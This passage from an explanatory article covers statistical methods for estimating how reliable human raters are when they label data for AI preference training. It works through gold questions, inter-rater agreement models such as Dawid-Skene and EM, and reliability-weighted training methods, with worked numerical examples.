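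Such a test could be short. If physicians answer 95% of the questions correctly and generalists 60%, about 97% of physicians and 4% of generalists would pass a 14-question test with a pass mark of 12. The questions are hard to produce. Each specialty needs its own set, since knowing about drug interactions doesn't make someone good at reading skin biopsies. A reward model is little help in finding them, because the most useful questions are often ones where its scores are wrong or uncertain. As Harvey and colleagues point out, gold labels are often expert labels used as a proxy for the truth, so a rater who is right where the experts are wrong will be marked wrong.

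### How raters recognize gold questions

The two criteria for gold questions can conflict. Most comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF are close calls, so a gold question with an obvious answer may stand out. Raters can also recognize a gold question by odd formatting or a topic that doesn't fit the project.

Reuse makes gold questions easier to spot. Only a few raters may see an ordinary item, but a developer with 50 gold questions will show each one to hundreds of raters. Raters who compare notes can work out that the items they have all seen are probably tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of collusion and warn that having too few gold questions leaves a system open to attack.

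Suppose a rater is careful on a share η of ordinary items, but recognizes a share g of the gold questions and is always careful on those. The test then measures g + (1-g)η instead of η. For example, a rater who is careful on half of the ordinary items and recognizes 60% of the gold questions will appear to be careful on 80% of items. Raters have more incentive to do this when a bonus depends on the result.

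Raters can game the repeat test too, by remembering or writing down their earlier choices. A longer delay between repeats makes remembering harder but doesn't stop someone who keeps notes. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that retesting takes time and money and can itself make raters careless as they get tired and relax their standards.

Developers can retire gold questions after a limited number of uses and match their difficulty and topics to the ordinary items. They can also generate new ones by altering items that already have trusted answers, as Oleson and colleagues proposed in 2011. Someone still has to check the altered items. For example, if the developer replaces lisinopril with a drug that doesn't interact with ibuprofen, the cautious response may no longer be the better one.

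## Estimating reliability from agreement between raters

Gold questions lose their value once raters can spot them. A developer can instead give the same ordinary items to several raters and compare their labels. Every shared item then serves as a test, so raters can't single out the test items, and the developer doesn't need an answer key. Under certain assumptions, the developer can estimate how often each rater is right from how often the raters agree with one another.

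### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dina read the same 1,000 chatbot responses and label whether each one contains a medical error, and about half of the responses do. Suppose also that the raters follow the one-coin model, in which each rater has a fixed probability of being right, whatever the true answer, as if flipping the same biased coin for every label. Finally, suppose their errors are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once the true answer is fixed.

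Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, this happens with probability pq + (1-p)(1-q). Let a = 2p-1 and b = 2q-1, so that a guesser scores 0 and a perfect rater scores 1. Then

P(two raters agree) = (1+ab)/2

Accurate raters agree with each other often because there is only one right answer. A guesser agrees with anyone half the time.

The developer finds that Ana and Ben agree on 74% of the responses, Ana and Dina on 58%, and Ben and Dina on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives

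ab = 0.48, ad = 0.16, bd = 0.12

where d is Dina's score. To find Ana's score, the developer multiplies the two products that contain a and divides by the one that doesn't:

a² = (ab × ad)/bd = (0.48 × 0.16)/0.12 = 0.64

So a is 0.8, and Ana's accuracy is (1+0.8)/2 = 0.9. The same calculation gives b = 0.6 and d = 0.2, so Ben's accuracy is 0.8 and Dina's is 0.6. The developer can calculate all three accuracies without knowing the answer to any item.

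*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) extends this calculation to any number of raters with a method called triangular estimation. It estimates each rater's reliability using the two other raters whose answers are most strongly related to each other.

The choice of pair matters because real agreement rates contain sampling error. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for Dina's accuracy but 5 points for Ana's. Ana's estimate is less precise, even though she is the better rater, because it requires dividing by bd, which is small and therefore noisy. With 100 items, Ben and Dina would agree less than half the time in about one sample in ten, and the formula would then have a negative number under the square root.

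The method also works with more than two answer options. *Vector Prism* (2025), a paper on animating graphics, assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the incorrect options and gives the agreement rate for k options as 1/k + k/(k-1) × (p-1/k)(q-1/k). With more options, two raters who are both wrong are less likely to pick the same answer.

### How much each vote should count

Suppose Ana says a response contains an error, and Ben and Dina say it doesn't. If there is an error, this combination of labels has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.072. If there isn't, it has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.048. The odds are 3 to 2 in favor of an error, so the developer should side with Ana, with 60% confidence.

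Taking logarithms turns these products into a weighted vote, in which a rater with accuracy p has the weight

weight = ln(p/(1-p))

| Rater | Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Dina | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Ben and Dina together have a weight of 1.79, so Ana outvotes them. A guesser has a weight of zero. Someone who is right only 40% of the time has a weight of -0.41, because reversing their answers would make them as useful as Dina. Bonald and Combes prove that no other rule makes fewer errors if the developer knows the accuracies and the two answers are equally common.

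If the answers aren't equally common, the developer adds a term to account for how common each one is. When only one response in ten contains an error, "no error" starts 2.20 ahead, so Ana's vote for an error only makes the two answers tie.

A simple majority vote would be right on 87.6% of the items, compared with 90% for Ana alone. The weighted vote always follows Ana, so it is also right on 90%. Ben's and Dina's labels never change its answer, but they do change how sure the developer should be, from 60% when both disagree with her to 98% when all three agree. Adding a second rater as good as Ben would change some answers, because the two of them together would outweigh Ana.

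### The Dawid-Skene model

Many raters make one kind of mistake more often than the other. A nervous rater might flag nearly every response that contains an error, along with many that don't. The Dawid-Skene model, originally designed for clinicians' records of patients, therefore gives each rater a table of error rates instead of a single accuracy. The nervous rater's table might look like this:

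| True answer | Rater says "error" | Rater says "no error" |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 95% | 5% |
| No error | 30% | 70% |

The rater's two answers now have different weights. Saying "error" adds ln(0.95/0.30) = 1.15 in favor of an error, while saying "no error" adds ln(0.70/0.05) = 2.64 against one. This rater rarely misses an error, so a "no error" answer is strong evidence that the response is fine. The one-coin model would treat this rater as 82.5% accurate and give both answers a weight of 1.55.

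The larger table needs more data because, with K answer options, it has K(K-1) free entries per rater, which is 2 for a yes/no question and 20 for a five-point scale. The average HelpSteer3 rater gave only about two dozen labels. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that the full model often fits the noise in small datasets.

*AGORA* (2026), which presents a method for combining ratings from AI judges, points out that Dawid-Skene is also wasteful because it ignores the order of a rating scale. It has to learn separately that a rater who confuses 4 with 5 is unlikely to confuse 1 with 5. A version of *AGORA* that uses the order needs only K parameters per judge.

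Another remedy is to group similar raters and pull each rater's table toward the group's, as described in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (Jin, Carman and colleagues, 2018). This makes the estimates steadier, but it may make a lone expert among generalists look like a generalist.

### Expectation-maximization, step by step

With known answers, the developer could fill in the tables by counting. With known tables, the developer could work out the answers by weighted voting. Expectation-maximization (EM) starts with a guess at the answers and alternates between these two calculations:

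1. Take the majority vote on each item as the starting answer.
2. Estimate each rater's table from the current answers. The estimated chance that a rater says "error" when there is one is the number of true errors the rater flagged, divided by the number of true errors the rater saw. An item that has a 70% chance of containing an error counts as 0.7 of one. Re-estimate how common each answer is in the same way.
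3. Recalculate the probability of each answer on every item. Multiply how common the answer is by each rater's chance of giving their label if that answer were true, then scale the results to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For Ana, Ben and Dina, the 1,000 items fall into four groups. Suppose each group divides evenly between "error" and "no error" majorities. Then both rows of each rater's table show the same accuracy, so the calculation needs only one number per rater.

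| Labels | Items | P(majority is right) after one round | P(majority is right) with the true accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 440 | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Dina disagrees | 300 | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Ben disagrees | 140 | 73.6% | 77.1% |
| Ana disagrees | 120 | 66.2% | 40.0% |

The algorithm starts by treating the majority as right on every item. Ana agreed with the majority on 880 items, Ben on 860 and Dina on 700, so step 2 estimates their accuracies at 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. Dina's estimate is much higher than her true accuracy because her own vote often decided the majority.

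Step 3 gives the probabilities in the third column. For example, when Ana disagrees, the odds that Ben and Dina are right are (0.86/0.14) × (0.70/0.30) ÷ (0.88/0.12), or about 1.95 to 1, a probability of 66.2%. Repeating step 2 with the new probabilities lowers Ana's accuracy to 0.86, Ben's to 0.84 and Dina's to 0.63.

The estimates eventually settle at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, but Ana's rises slowly. Until the 13th round, the algorithm rejects her answer whenever the other two raters disagree with her, so stopping after ten rounds would give the same answers as a majority vote.

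*Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) speeds up the algorithm by rounding every answer to a definite yes or no after each iteration. This version ran up to 7.8 times faster, usually with similar accuracy. In this example, though, it would return the majority vote, because the majority answer is still the more likely one in all four groups after the first iteration. Rounding therefore restores the starting answers, and the algorithm stops.

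The starting point also matters. If the developer began with a 50% chance of an error on every item, each rater's labels would look unrelated to the truth. Every later round would then return 50% for every item, so the estimates would never improve.

### Item difficulty

So far, a rater's accuracy has been the same on every item. GLAD, a 2009 model, adds a difficulty for each item. In a form equivalent to the one that Jin and colleagues give,

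P(rater is right on item) = 1/(1+exp(-s/h))

where s is the rater's skill and h, always positive, is the item's difficulty. On an item with h = 1, a rater's skill equals their log-odds weight, so Ana, Ben and Dina have skills of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. On an item twice as difficult, their accuracies fall to 75%, 67% and 55%. As difficulty rises further, everyone approaches 50%.

EM can fit this model too, though step 2 needs a numerical search because counting no longer works. An item's difficulty affects how confident the developer should be in its answer and how much the item counts toward each rater's skill, so a rater who happened to get a batch of hard items loses less credit for missing them. For a yes/no question with equally common answers, difficulty doesn't change which answer wins the vote, because it divides all the raters' weights on the item by the same number.

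GLAD cannot represent a question that misleads competent people, because it gives any rater with positive skill a better than 50% chance of being right on every question. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) instead uses models from educational testing. The simplest replaces s/h with s-h, so a rater can do worse than chance on an item that is too hard for them. A generalist with a skill of 1.39 would be right 20% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 2.77.

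This flexibility is hard to use without an answer key. If 80% of raters get a hard question wrong, their labels look the same as those on an easy question with the opposite answer. The model could distinguish the two cases only by relying on the few raters who have proved reliable on other items.

### Overlap

These methods can't assess a rater whose items nobody else labels. Even when every item has several labels, pairs of raters may share too few items. Every comparison in HelpSteer3 has several labels, but if NVIDIA's vendors had assigned items at random, two typical raters would have shared about 0.015 items on average, and most pairs would have shared none.

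EM partly avoids this by comparing each rater with all the others at once. The number of labels per rater still limits how precisely accuracy can be estimated. With 25 labels from a rater who is 80% accurate, even a developer who knew every true answer would measure that accuracy with a standard error of 8 points.

Bonald and Combes calculate how many items any method needs to estimate all the raters' accuracies to a given precision. Halving the share of items that each rater labels quadruples the number of items needed, because the developer can compare two raters only on items they both label. If the raters' scores on the 2p-1 scale also halve, the number rises by a further factor of about 16, because weak raters agree so close to 50% of the time that it takes a very large sample to distinguish their agreement from chance.

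Simpler models need less overlap between raters. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) proves guarantees for the one-coin model that require far fewer items than its guarantees for the full Dawid-Skene model. One reason is that comparing raters in pairs is enough to estimate the one-coin model. Some methods for the full model compare three raters' labels on the same item, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that estimating these three-way patterns reliably normally takes many labels.

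### Three informative raters

Agreement between two raters is usually not enough to determine how accurate each one is. If they agree on 74% of items, their accuracies could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 1.0 and 0.74, and rating more items would not show which pair is correct. Adding a third rater who guesses would not help, because a guesser agrees with each of them half the time in either case.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) describes an exception. Two raters are enough if the developer can split the items into two groups with different proportions of "yes" answers, such as responses from a better and a worse chatbot. The developer doesn't need to know the proportions, but each rater must have the same error rates in both groups. That might not hold if the better chatbot's mistakes are harder to notice.

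The raters' errors must also be conditionally independent. If Ben and Dina both paste the items into the same chatbot, they will agree on its mistakes and both look more accurate than they are. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct an example with three raters in which a method that assumes independence assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer, even though it uses each rater's correct error rates.

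### The orientation problem

Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. In the calculation for Ana, a² is 0.64, so a could be 0.8 or -0.8. More generally, the model fits the labels equally well if the developer swaps every true answer and replaces each accuracy p with 1-p, so the developer can't tell from the labels alone whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong.

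The developer has to settle this with an assumption. Bonald and Combes assume that the average of the raters' 2p-1 scores is positive. Starting EM from the majority vote relies on a similar assumption. Wullschleger and colleagues consider this safe enough in practice, because a flip would probably require more than half of the labels to be wrong.

Specialist questions can meet that condition. In the earlier example, physicians picked the cautious ibuprofen response 95% of the time and careful generalists picked it 20% of the time. If one physician and two generalists label many such comparisons, the generalists agree with each other on 68% of them and with the physician on only 23%.

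Triangular estimation gets the size of each rater's score right but the signs wrong, because the average score is negative. It puts the generalists' accuracy at 80% and the physician's at 5%. The physician's weight becomes -2.94, so a vote from the physician for the cautious response counts heavily against it. If the physician votes that way and both generalists choose the friendly response, the model gives odds of 304 to 1 that the friendly response is better.

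Majority vote would be right on 34% of these comparisons. The wrongly oriented model would be right on 5%, because the physician's negative weight is so large that the model always chooses the opposite of the physician's answer. Reversing the signs of the estimates would make the model right on 95%.

A little outside information is enough to prevent this. Hanada and Futami suggest designating one rater whom the developer assumes to be better than chance, which here could be the physician. A few gold questions would also work. If a rater is either 90% or 10% accurate, checking whether they get at least two out of three gold questions right will identify which with 97% probability.

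Orientation can also fail when the crowd as a whole is only slightly better than chance. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 raters, each labeling about a quarter of 10,000 items. Two were right 95% of the time, two were right 5% of the time, and the other 46 were right about 51% of the time. EM started from a more sophisticated guess than the majority vote but was still wrong on 40.4% of items after ten rounds. Triangular estimation was wrong on 19.2%, close to the 18.1% achievable when the raters' accuracies are known. When the 46 ordinary raters were right about 58% of the time, EM's error rate fell to 12.7%, almost the best possible.

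### How much weighting gains in practice

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared three ways of combining labels: majority vote, Dawid-Skene and a simple reliability weight that a company had used in production. The comparison used a simulation with 12 raters and 1,500 yes/no items. Five raters were experts with accuracies between 85% and 97%, five were mediocre at 58–72%, and two were at or below chance. Under the reliability-weight method, each rater starts with a weight of 1, gains 0.1 for agreeing with the weighted verdict and loses 0.1 for disagreeing, within limits of 0 and 2.

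| Labels per item | Majority vote | Simple reliability weight | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% |

With three labels per item, the simple weight did no better than a majority vote. The weight of any rater who agrees with the verdict more than half the time gradually rises to the limit, and the median final weight was 2.0 for both experts and mediocre raters. Even the two worst raters ended with a median of 1.9. When three raters have nearly equal weights, their weighted verdict is the same as a majority vote. Log-odds weights would have given a 95% accurate rater almost five times the weight of a 65% accurate one. Running the simple rule over the data up to 20 times didn't help.

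The log-odds weights probably account for most of Dawid-Skene's advantage. Beskorovainyi credits the method's full table of error rates, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because each simulated rater in this comparison was equally accurate whichever answer was correct. The table did matter in a variant where raters missed true positives more often than they raised false alarms, and Dawid-Skene's lead over majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

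Better labels also produced a better model. Beskorovainyi trained a text classifier on the combined labels and measured its F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. With three labels per item, the classifier scored 0.956 with majority vote or the simple weight, 0.973 with Dawid-Skene and 0.997 with perfect labels.

The simulation favored Dawid-Skene because the raters made independent errors and each gave at least 375 labels. Gains on human labels are smaller and less dependable. Wullschleger and colleagues tested majority vote, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and several other models on six datasets with trusted answers. Their educational-testing models came first on four of the six, but by small margins. On one image dataset with about 51 labels per image, majority vote was already right 99.2% of the time, so there was almost no room to improve. Dawid-Skene did well on photographs of lookalike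 animals, where raters tend to confuse particular pairs of species.

Weighting can also make the answers worse. Bonald and Combes found that triangular estimation cut the error rate from 14% to 3% on a dataset of relevance judgments for web pages, and EM cut it to 6%. But on RTE, a dataset in which raters judge whether one sentence follows from another, majority vote was wrong on 10% of items, EM on 16% and triangular estimation on 38%. Two typical raters shared only two or three items in either dataset, so low overlap alone doesn't explain the difference. The web raters gave more labels each, 88 on average compared with 49 for RTE. Bonald and Combes had removed everyone with fewer than ten labels, because otherwise none of the methods consistently matched the majority vote.

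A different implementation can also change the result. Sinha and colleagues tested seven datasets, including RTE, and Dawid-Skene and its fast version generally beat majority vote. On the BM dataset, however, the fast version and another weighted vote did slightly worse.

A developer looking for informed raters may care more about the ranking of raters than about the combined answers. Wullschleger and colleagues estimated each rater's ability twice, once from the labels alone and once with the trusted answers. The two estimates were strongly correlated on five of the six datasets. The exception was CIFAR10N, a set of 50,000 images with only three labels each.

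## Estimating reliability while training on preference comparisons

All the agreement methods need several labels on the same item, and most preference data doesn't have them. A user who clicks thumbs-up in a private chat is the only person who judges that response. Paid comparisons often get only one rater too, because the same number of labels then covers more comparisons.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that depends on having several labels for each comparison. It fits the Dawid-Skene model, then gives each comparison a training weight that rises with the agreement among its reliable raters, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote. A comparison judged by only one rater is always unanimous, so it gets the highest possible weight regardless of who the rater is.

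### Linking raters through the reward model

A developer can instead compare each rater's labels with the reward model's predictions. Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey that a reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 in one version of Meta's Llama) and computes the score from that list. Every rater's labels adjust the same model, so one rater's labels change its predictions about items that only other raters have seen.

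Suppose Ana judges responses about blood-pressure drugs and Ben judges responses about cough medicine, so they never see the same item. If Ana prefers responses that warn about interactions, training on her labels will make the model score such responses higher. The model will then predict many of Ben's choices if he is paying attention, and about half of them if he is clicking at random.

This works only if the model learns something that the two sets of items have in common. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves that labels can determine both the rewards and the raters' relative reliability when raters share some comparisons. It says that linking raters through a shared model helps training in practice but carries no such guarantee.

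### Two formulas for an unreliable rater

Both of the standard formulas add one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry model. Write σ(x) for 1/(1+exp(-x)), and let rw and rl be the rewards of responses w and l. Crowd-BT, from 2013, mixes the right preference with the reversed one:

P(rater prefers w to l) = q × σ(rw-rl) + (1-q) × σ(rl-rw)

A reliable rater has q = 1, a random one has q = 0.5, and one who consistently reverses the right preference has q = 0. The Boltzmann-rational model multiplies the reward gap instead:

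P(rater prefers w to l) = σ(β(rw-rl))

Here β is 1 for a reliable rater, 0 for a random one and -1 for a reversed one. The two formulas nearly coincide on close calls if β = 2q-1, but they differ on easy items:

| Reward gap | Reliable rater | Crowd-BT, q = 0.9 | Boltzmann, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 90.0% | 99.8% |

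Under Crowd-BT, this rater gets one comparison in ten wrong, however obvious the comparison is. This model suits someone who sometimes stops reading, and its formula is the same as for a rater who is careful on 80% of items and flips a coin on the rest. The Boltzmann model suits someone who misses small differences but notices large ones. Under that model, this rater should slip only once in about 600 comparisons at a gap of 8, so a slip on an obvious item is very strong evidence of unreliability, and a single misclick can lower β a lot.

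### Fixing the scale

In the Boltzmann model, only the product of β and the reward gap matters. A gap of 2 with β = 0.5 gives the same 73% chance of choosing the higher-reward response as a gap of 4 with β = 0.25. The developer could double every reward and halve every β without changing any prediction, so the labels can't determine either scale. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the predictions unchanged.

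The usual fix is to choose a scale by convention. The developer can shift and rescale the rewards so that their mean is 0 and their root mean square is 1, then adjust every β to keep the products the same. Hosseini and colleagues instead scale the βs so that the largest absolute value is 1. Under either convention, β measures raters only relative to one another, and a value of 1 no longer means that a rater is perfect.

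In Crowd-BT, rescaling the rewards cannot exactly offset a change in q, because the 90% ceiling in the table does not change when the rewards grow. But if a dataset contains only close calls, no rater gets near the ceiling, and q and the size of the rewards become hard to estimate separately.

Both conventions leave the sign of the rewards undetermined. Flipping the sign of every reward and every β doesn't change the Boltzmann model's predictions, and flipping the sign of every reward while replacing every q with 1-q doesn't change Crowd-BT's. This is the orientation problem again, but here a developer who gets the sign wrong trains a model to write the worse response.

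### The BoRaEM algorithm

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fit the Boltzmann model with an algorithm called BoRaEM, a form of expectation-maximization. The logistic curve σ makes the best β and rewards hard to compute directly. BoRaEM replaces the curve, for each comparison, with a quadratic function whose maximum has a simple formula, and keeps updating the quadratics as the estimates improve:

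1. Set every reward to 0 and every β to 0.8.
2. For each comparison, multiply the rater's β by the current reward gap to get x. Then calculate κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), or 1/4 if x is 0. This number sets how sharply the quadratic curves.
3. Hold the rewards fixed and update each rater's β.
4. Hold every β fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Labels from raters with β near 0 have little effect, and labels from raters with a negative β count in reverse.
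5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times, then center and rescale the rewards.
6. Go back to step 2 until the fit stops improving.

In the first round, step 4 has to come before step 3. Every reward starts at zero, so running step 3 first would set every β to zero and stall the algorithm.

The update in step 3 is

β = Σd / (2Σκd²)

where d is the reward of the response the rater chose minus the reward of the one they rejected, and the sums run over that rater's comparisons. Choosing the higher-scoring response makes d positive, and choosing the lower-scoring one makes it negative. Contradicting the model on a large gap costs more than contradicting it on a close call.

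Suppose a rater judges ten comparisons, each with a gap of 1, and agrees with the current rewards on eight of them. The sum of d is 8 - 2 = 6, so with κ at 1/4, β is 6/5 = 1.2. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the rewards unchanged takes β to 1.39, the same as Ben's log-odds weight for 80% accuracy. A rater who agreed with the rewards five times would get a β of 0, and one who agreed twice would get -1.39.

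Ten labels are weak evidence, so the working version of BoRaEM pulls β toward zero by adding 1 to Σκd² before dividing. This lowers β from 1.39 to 0.90 for the rater with eight agreements out of ten, while a rater with 80 out of 100 gets 1.31.

### What happened when spammers joined

Shejole and colleagues tested BoRaEM on two sets of human comparisons with known answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters made 250,249 judgments about which of two people looked older. In Passage, 624 raters made 11,763 judgments about which of two texts was harder to read.

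| Method | FaceAge accuracy | Passage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Modeling reliability barely helped on FaceAge, probably because its creators had already used gold questions to remove bad raters. Crowd-BT did best on Passage. BoRaEM's clearest advantage was speed. It took about 7 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

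The differences grew when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of all raters. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. A further test mixed these types in equal numbers. Each spammer labeled about as many comparisons as an ordinary rater.

On FaceAge, BoRaEM, HBTL and HTCV held up best. HBTL and HTCV are methods from 2020 that, like BoRaEM, give each rater a coefficient that can be negative. Crowd-BT came next, along with FactorBT, which models the influence of irrelevant features such as screen position. Plain Bradley-Terry got much worse, as did Rank Centrality, which has no term for the rater, and BARP, which models raters' bias toward groups of items but not their competence. On Passage, Crowd-BT held up as well as the leading methods. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how FactorBT did there.

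Estimating reliability can also make results worse. In a simulation with 500 raters, none of whom reversed their preferences, plain Bradley-Terry beat BoRaEM and Crowd-BT when comparisons were scarce (as few as four per rater), because the extra parameters in those methods fit noise. A developer who has few labels per rater and no reason to suspect sabotage may do better with plain Bradley-Terry.

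BoRaEM also estimates a separate reward for each item, which works for FaceAge because the average photo appears in about 55 comparisons. A chatbot's response may appear in only one, so a developer applying the same idea to chatbots has to compute rewards from the text of the responses.

### Learning reliability from one label per item

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, put the Crowd-BT formula inside direct preference optimization and similar training methods. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the response the rater chose. The probability that the label is correct is then

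c = pq / (pq + (1-p)(1-q))

Training moves p, the model's probability that the rater's choice is better, toward c, the probability that the label is correct given p and the rater's reliability q. The rater's new q is the average of c over their labels. Suppose p is 0.2. Ordinary training would raise p in proportion to 1 - p, or 0.8, while this method changes it in proportion to c - p. With q = 0.9, c is 0.69 and c - p is 0.49. With q = 0.6, c - p is only 0.07, and with q below 0.5 it is negative, so training on the label lowers p.

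In tests with two base models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, *RE-PO* raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot responses, by up to 7 percentage points. It also improved results on MultiPref, a dataset with several human raters.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea to questions with a fixed set of answers. They fine-tune a language model and learn one expertise value e for each rater at the same time. With K answer options,

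P(rater gives a label) = e × P(model gives that label) + (1-e)/K

The test used Flan-T5 models of up to 780 million parameters and real labels from four datasets. For each dataset, the researchers kept only the raters who agreed with the trusted answers most and least often. When they trained on one label per item, REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.8 to 7.7 points on three datasets. On the fourth, where trained raters were about equally good, the gain was at most 0.4 points. Selecting extreme raters favored REALM, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical pool of raters.

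They also simulated raters with known accuracy. REALM's expertise values had rank correlations with the true values of 0.87, 0.87 and 1.00 in three pools of three raters each, where 0.87 was the highest possible score for the two pools that contained ties. In pools of five and ten raters, the correlations ranged from 0.82 to 1.00. The values themselves were less dependable, as the pool with one good rater and two bad ones shows:

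| Question set | Answer options | Learned value, rater right 90% of the time | Learned values, two raters right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.90 | 0.01, 0.01 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.96 | 0.26, 0.25 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.84 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.98 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.28 | 0.00, 0.00 |

On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, REALM gave the good rater a reliability of only 0.28. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that with two options, the model's prediction is hard to tell apart from a random guess. The simulation may have added to the problem, because a rater who is right 10% of the time on two-choice questions is usually reversing the answer, and REALM can't represent this with a reliability below zero. Preference comparisons also have two choices, so this weakness matters for them.

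The model trained with REALM still did well, answering 76% of PIQA questions correctly with the largest Flan-T5. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels got 26%, worse than guessing, because two thirds of the labels came from reversed raters. The language model's earlier training probably helped it follow the one good rater's labels. When all three raters labeled every OpenBookQA item, Dawid-Skene, which uses only the labels, led to 19% accuracy, compared with 57% for REALM.

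REALM's performance depended on its settings. When the expertise values adapted slowly, accuracy on PIQA with the mid-sized model fell from about 66% to 41%, because the language model had learned the bad labels before REALM could discount them. A developer without trusted answers to check against might not notice the drop.

### Reversing a rater's labels

Hosseini and colleagues make use of reversed raters in a trust-or-flip method for training simulated robots, where raters compare clips of a robot's behavior. The method uses the Boltzmann formula and learns a trust value for each rater together with the reward model. After each label, trust moves in proportion to

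(1 if the rater chose the first clip, otherwise 0, minus the predicted probability) × reward gap

Trust rises for raters who agree with the current rewards, falls below zero for those who consistently disagree with them, and moves toward zero for those who answer at random.

The outcome depends heavily on how training starts. If the reward model starts with every score at zero and every rater equally trusted, the majority of raters sets the direction of the first step. In simulations with three reliable raters and one reversed rater, this start led to the right orientation in all 200 runs. Large random starting scores did so in only 36% of runs, because the early trust values favored raters who happened to agree with those scores. With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the zero start failed in every run.

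Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with four raters who never judged the same pair. When one of the four was reversed, their method trained a robot arm to sweep an object into a target about 85% of the time, while ordinary training on the same labels had a success rate near zero. When the fourth rater was random instead, every method had some success and the gap narrowed. A reversed rater can be more useful than a random one. With two reliable and two random raters, adding a reversed fifth rater gave a walking robot an average score of 533 after 500 comparisons, compared with 263 for a random fifth rater, though the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

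The researchers also tried the Crowd-BT formula on the same walking task. Training was slower and reached a score of about 850, against 950 for trust-or-flip. The setup favored the Boltzmann formula, because trust-or-flip had extra steps to stabilize training and the simulated raters were defined by their β.

Real raters are rarely that consistent. In a simulation where one rater reversed the answer only some of the time, trust in that rater ended up near zero or slightly positive, so the method mostly ignored them.

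### Weighting single labels

Even a reliable rater can misclick, so *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) uses Crowd-BT's formula but gives a weight, q, to each comparison instead of each rater. The label counts as given when q is 1, has no effect when q is 0.5, and is reversed when q is 0.

With as many weights as labels, training could reduce the influence of any label the model didn't fit. The method therefore penalizes lowering a weight, which keeps most weights at exactly 1. It first trains a model in the ordinary way, then lowers the weights of labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions, trains again and repeats.

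Luo and colleagues prove a limit on what this can achieve. Suppose a label is equally likely to be intact or flipped. Even someone who knew the true reward gap d would misjudge which it was with probability

1/(1+exp(|d|))

That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 5% for a gap of 3. Pooling a rater's labels helps a great deal. If a rater is either always reliable or always reversed, 25 labels with a gap of 1 would be enough to tell which, with an error of less than 1%. But pooling can't identify which label a good rater got wrong.

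The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons, with a share of the labels flipped at random. A reward model then compared the results with a model trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Labels flipped | Ordinary direct preference optimization | PLC-DPO, a rival correction method | Reliability-weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
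| 10% | 45.9% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The reliability-weighted version maintained its win rate as the flips increased, even though it detected only about 30% of them and the researchers hadn't flipped at least half of the labels it down-weighted. It also gained 2.8 points with no added flips. Some of those unflipped labels may have been wrong in the original data, but part of the benefit may come from giving less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability.

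### Expertise varies by subject

A single reliability number averages over a rater's subjects and can be wrong for every one of them. Suppose a physician labels 20 medical comparisons with a q of 0.95 and 80 coding comparisons with a q of 0.6. The overall q is 0.67. If labels are weighted by log-odds, using this overall q gives the medical labels about a quarter of the weight they should have and the coding labels 1.7 times what they should.

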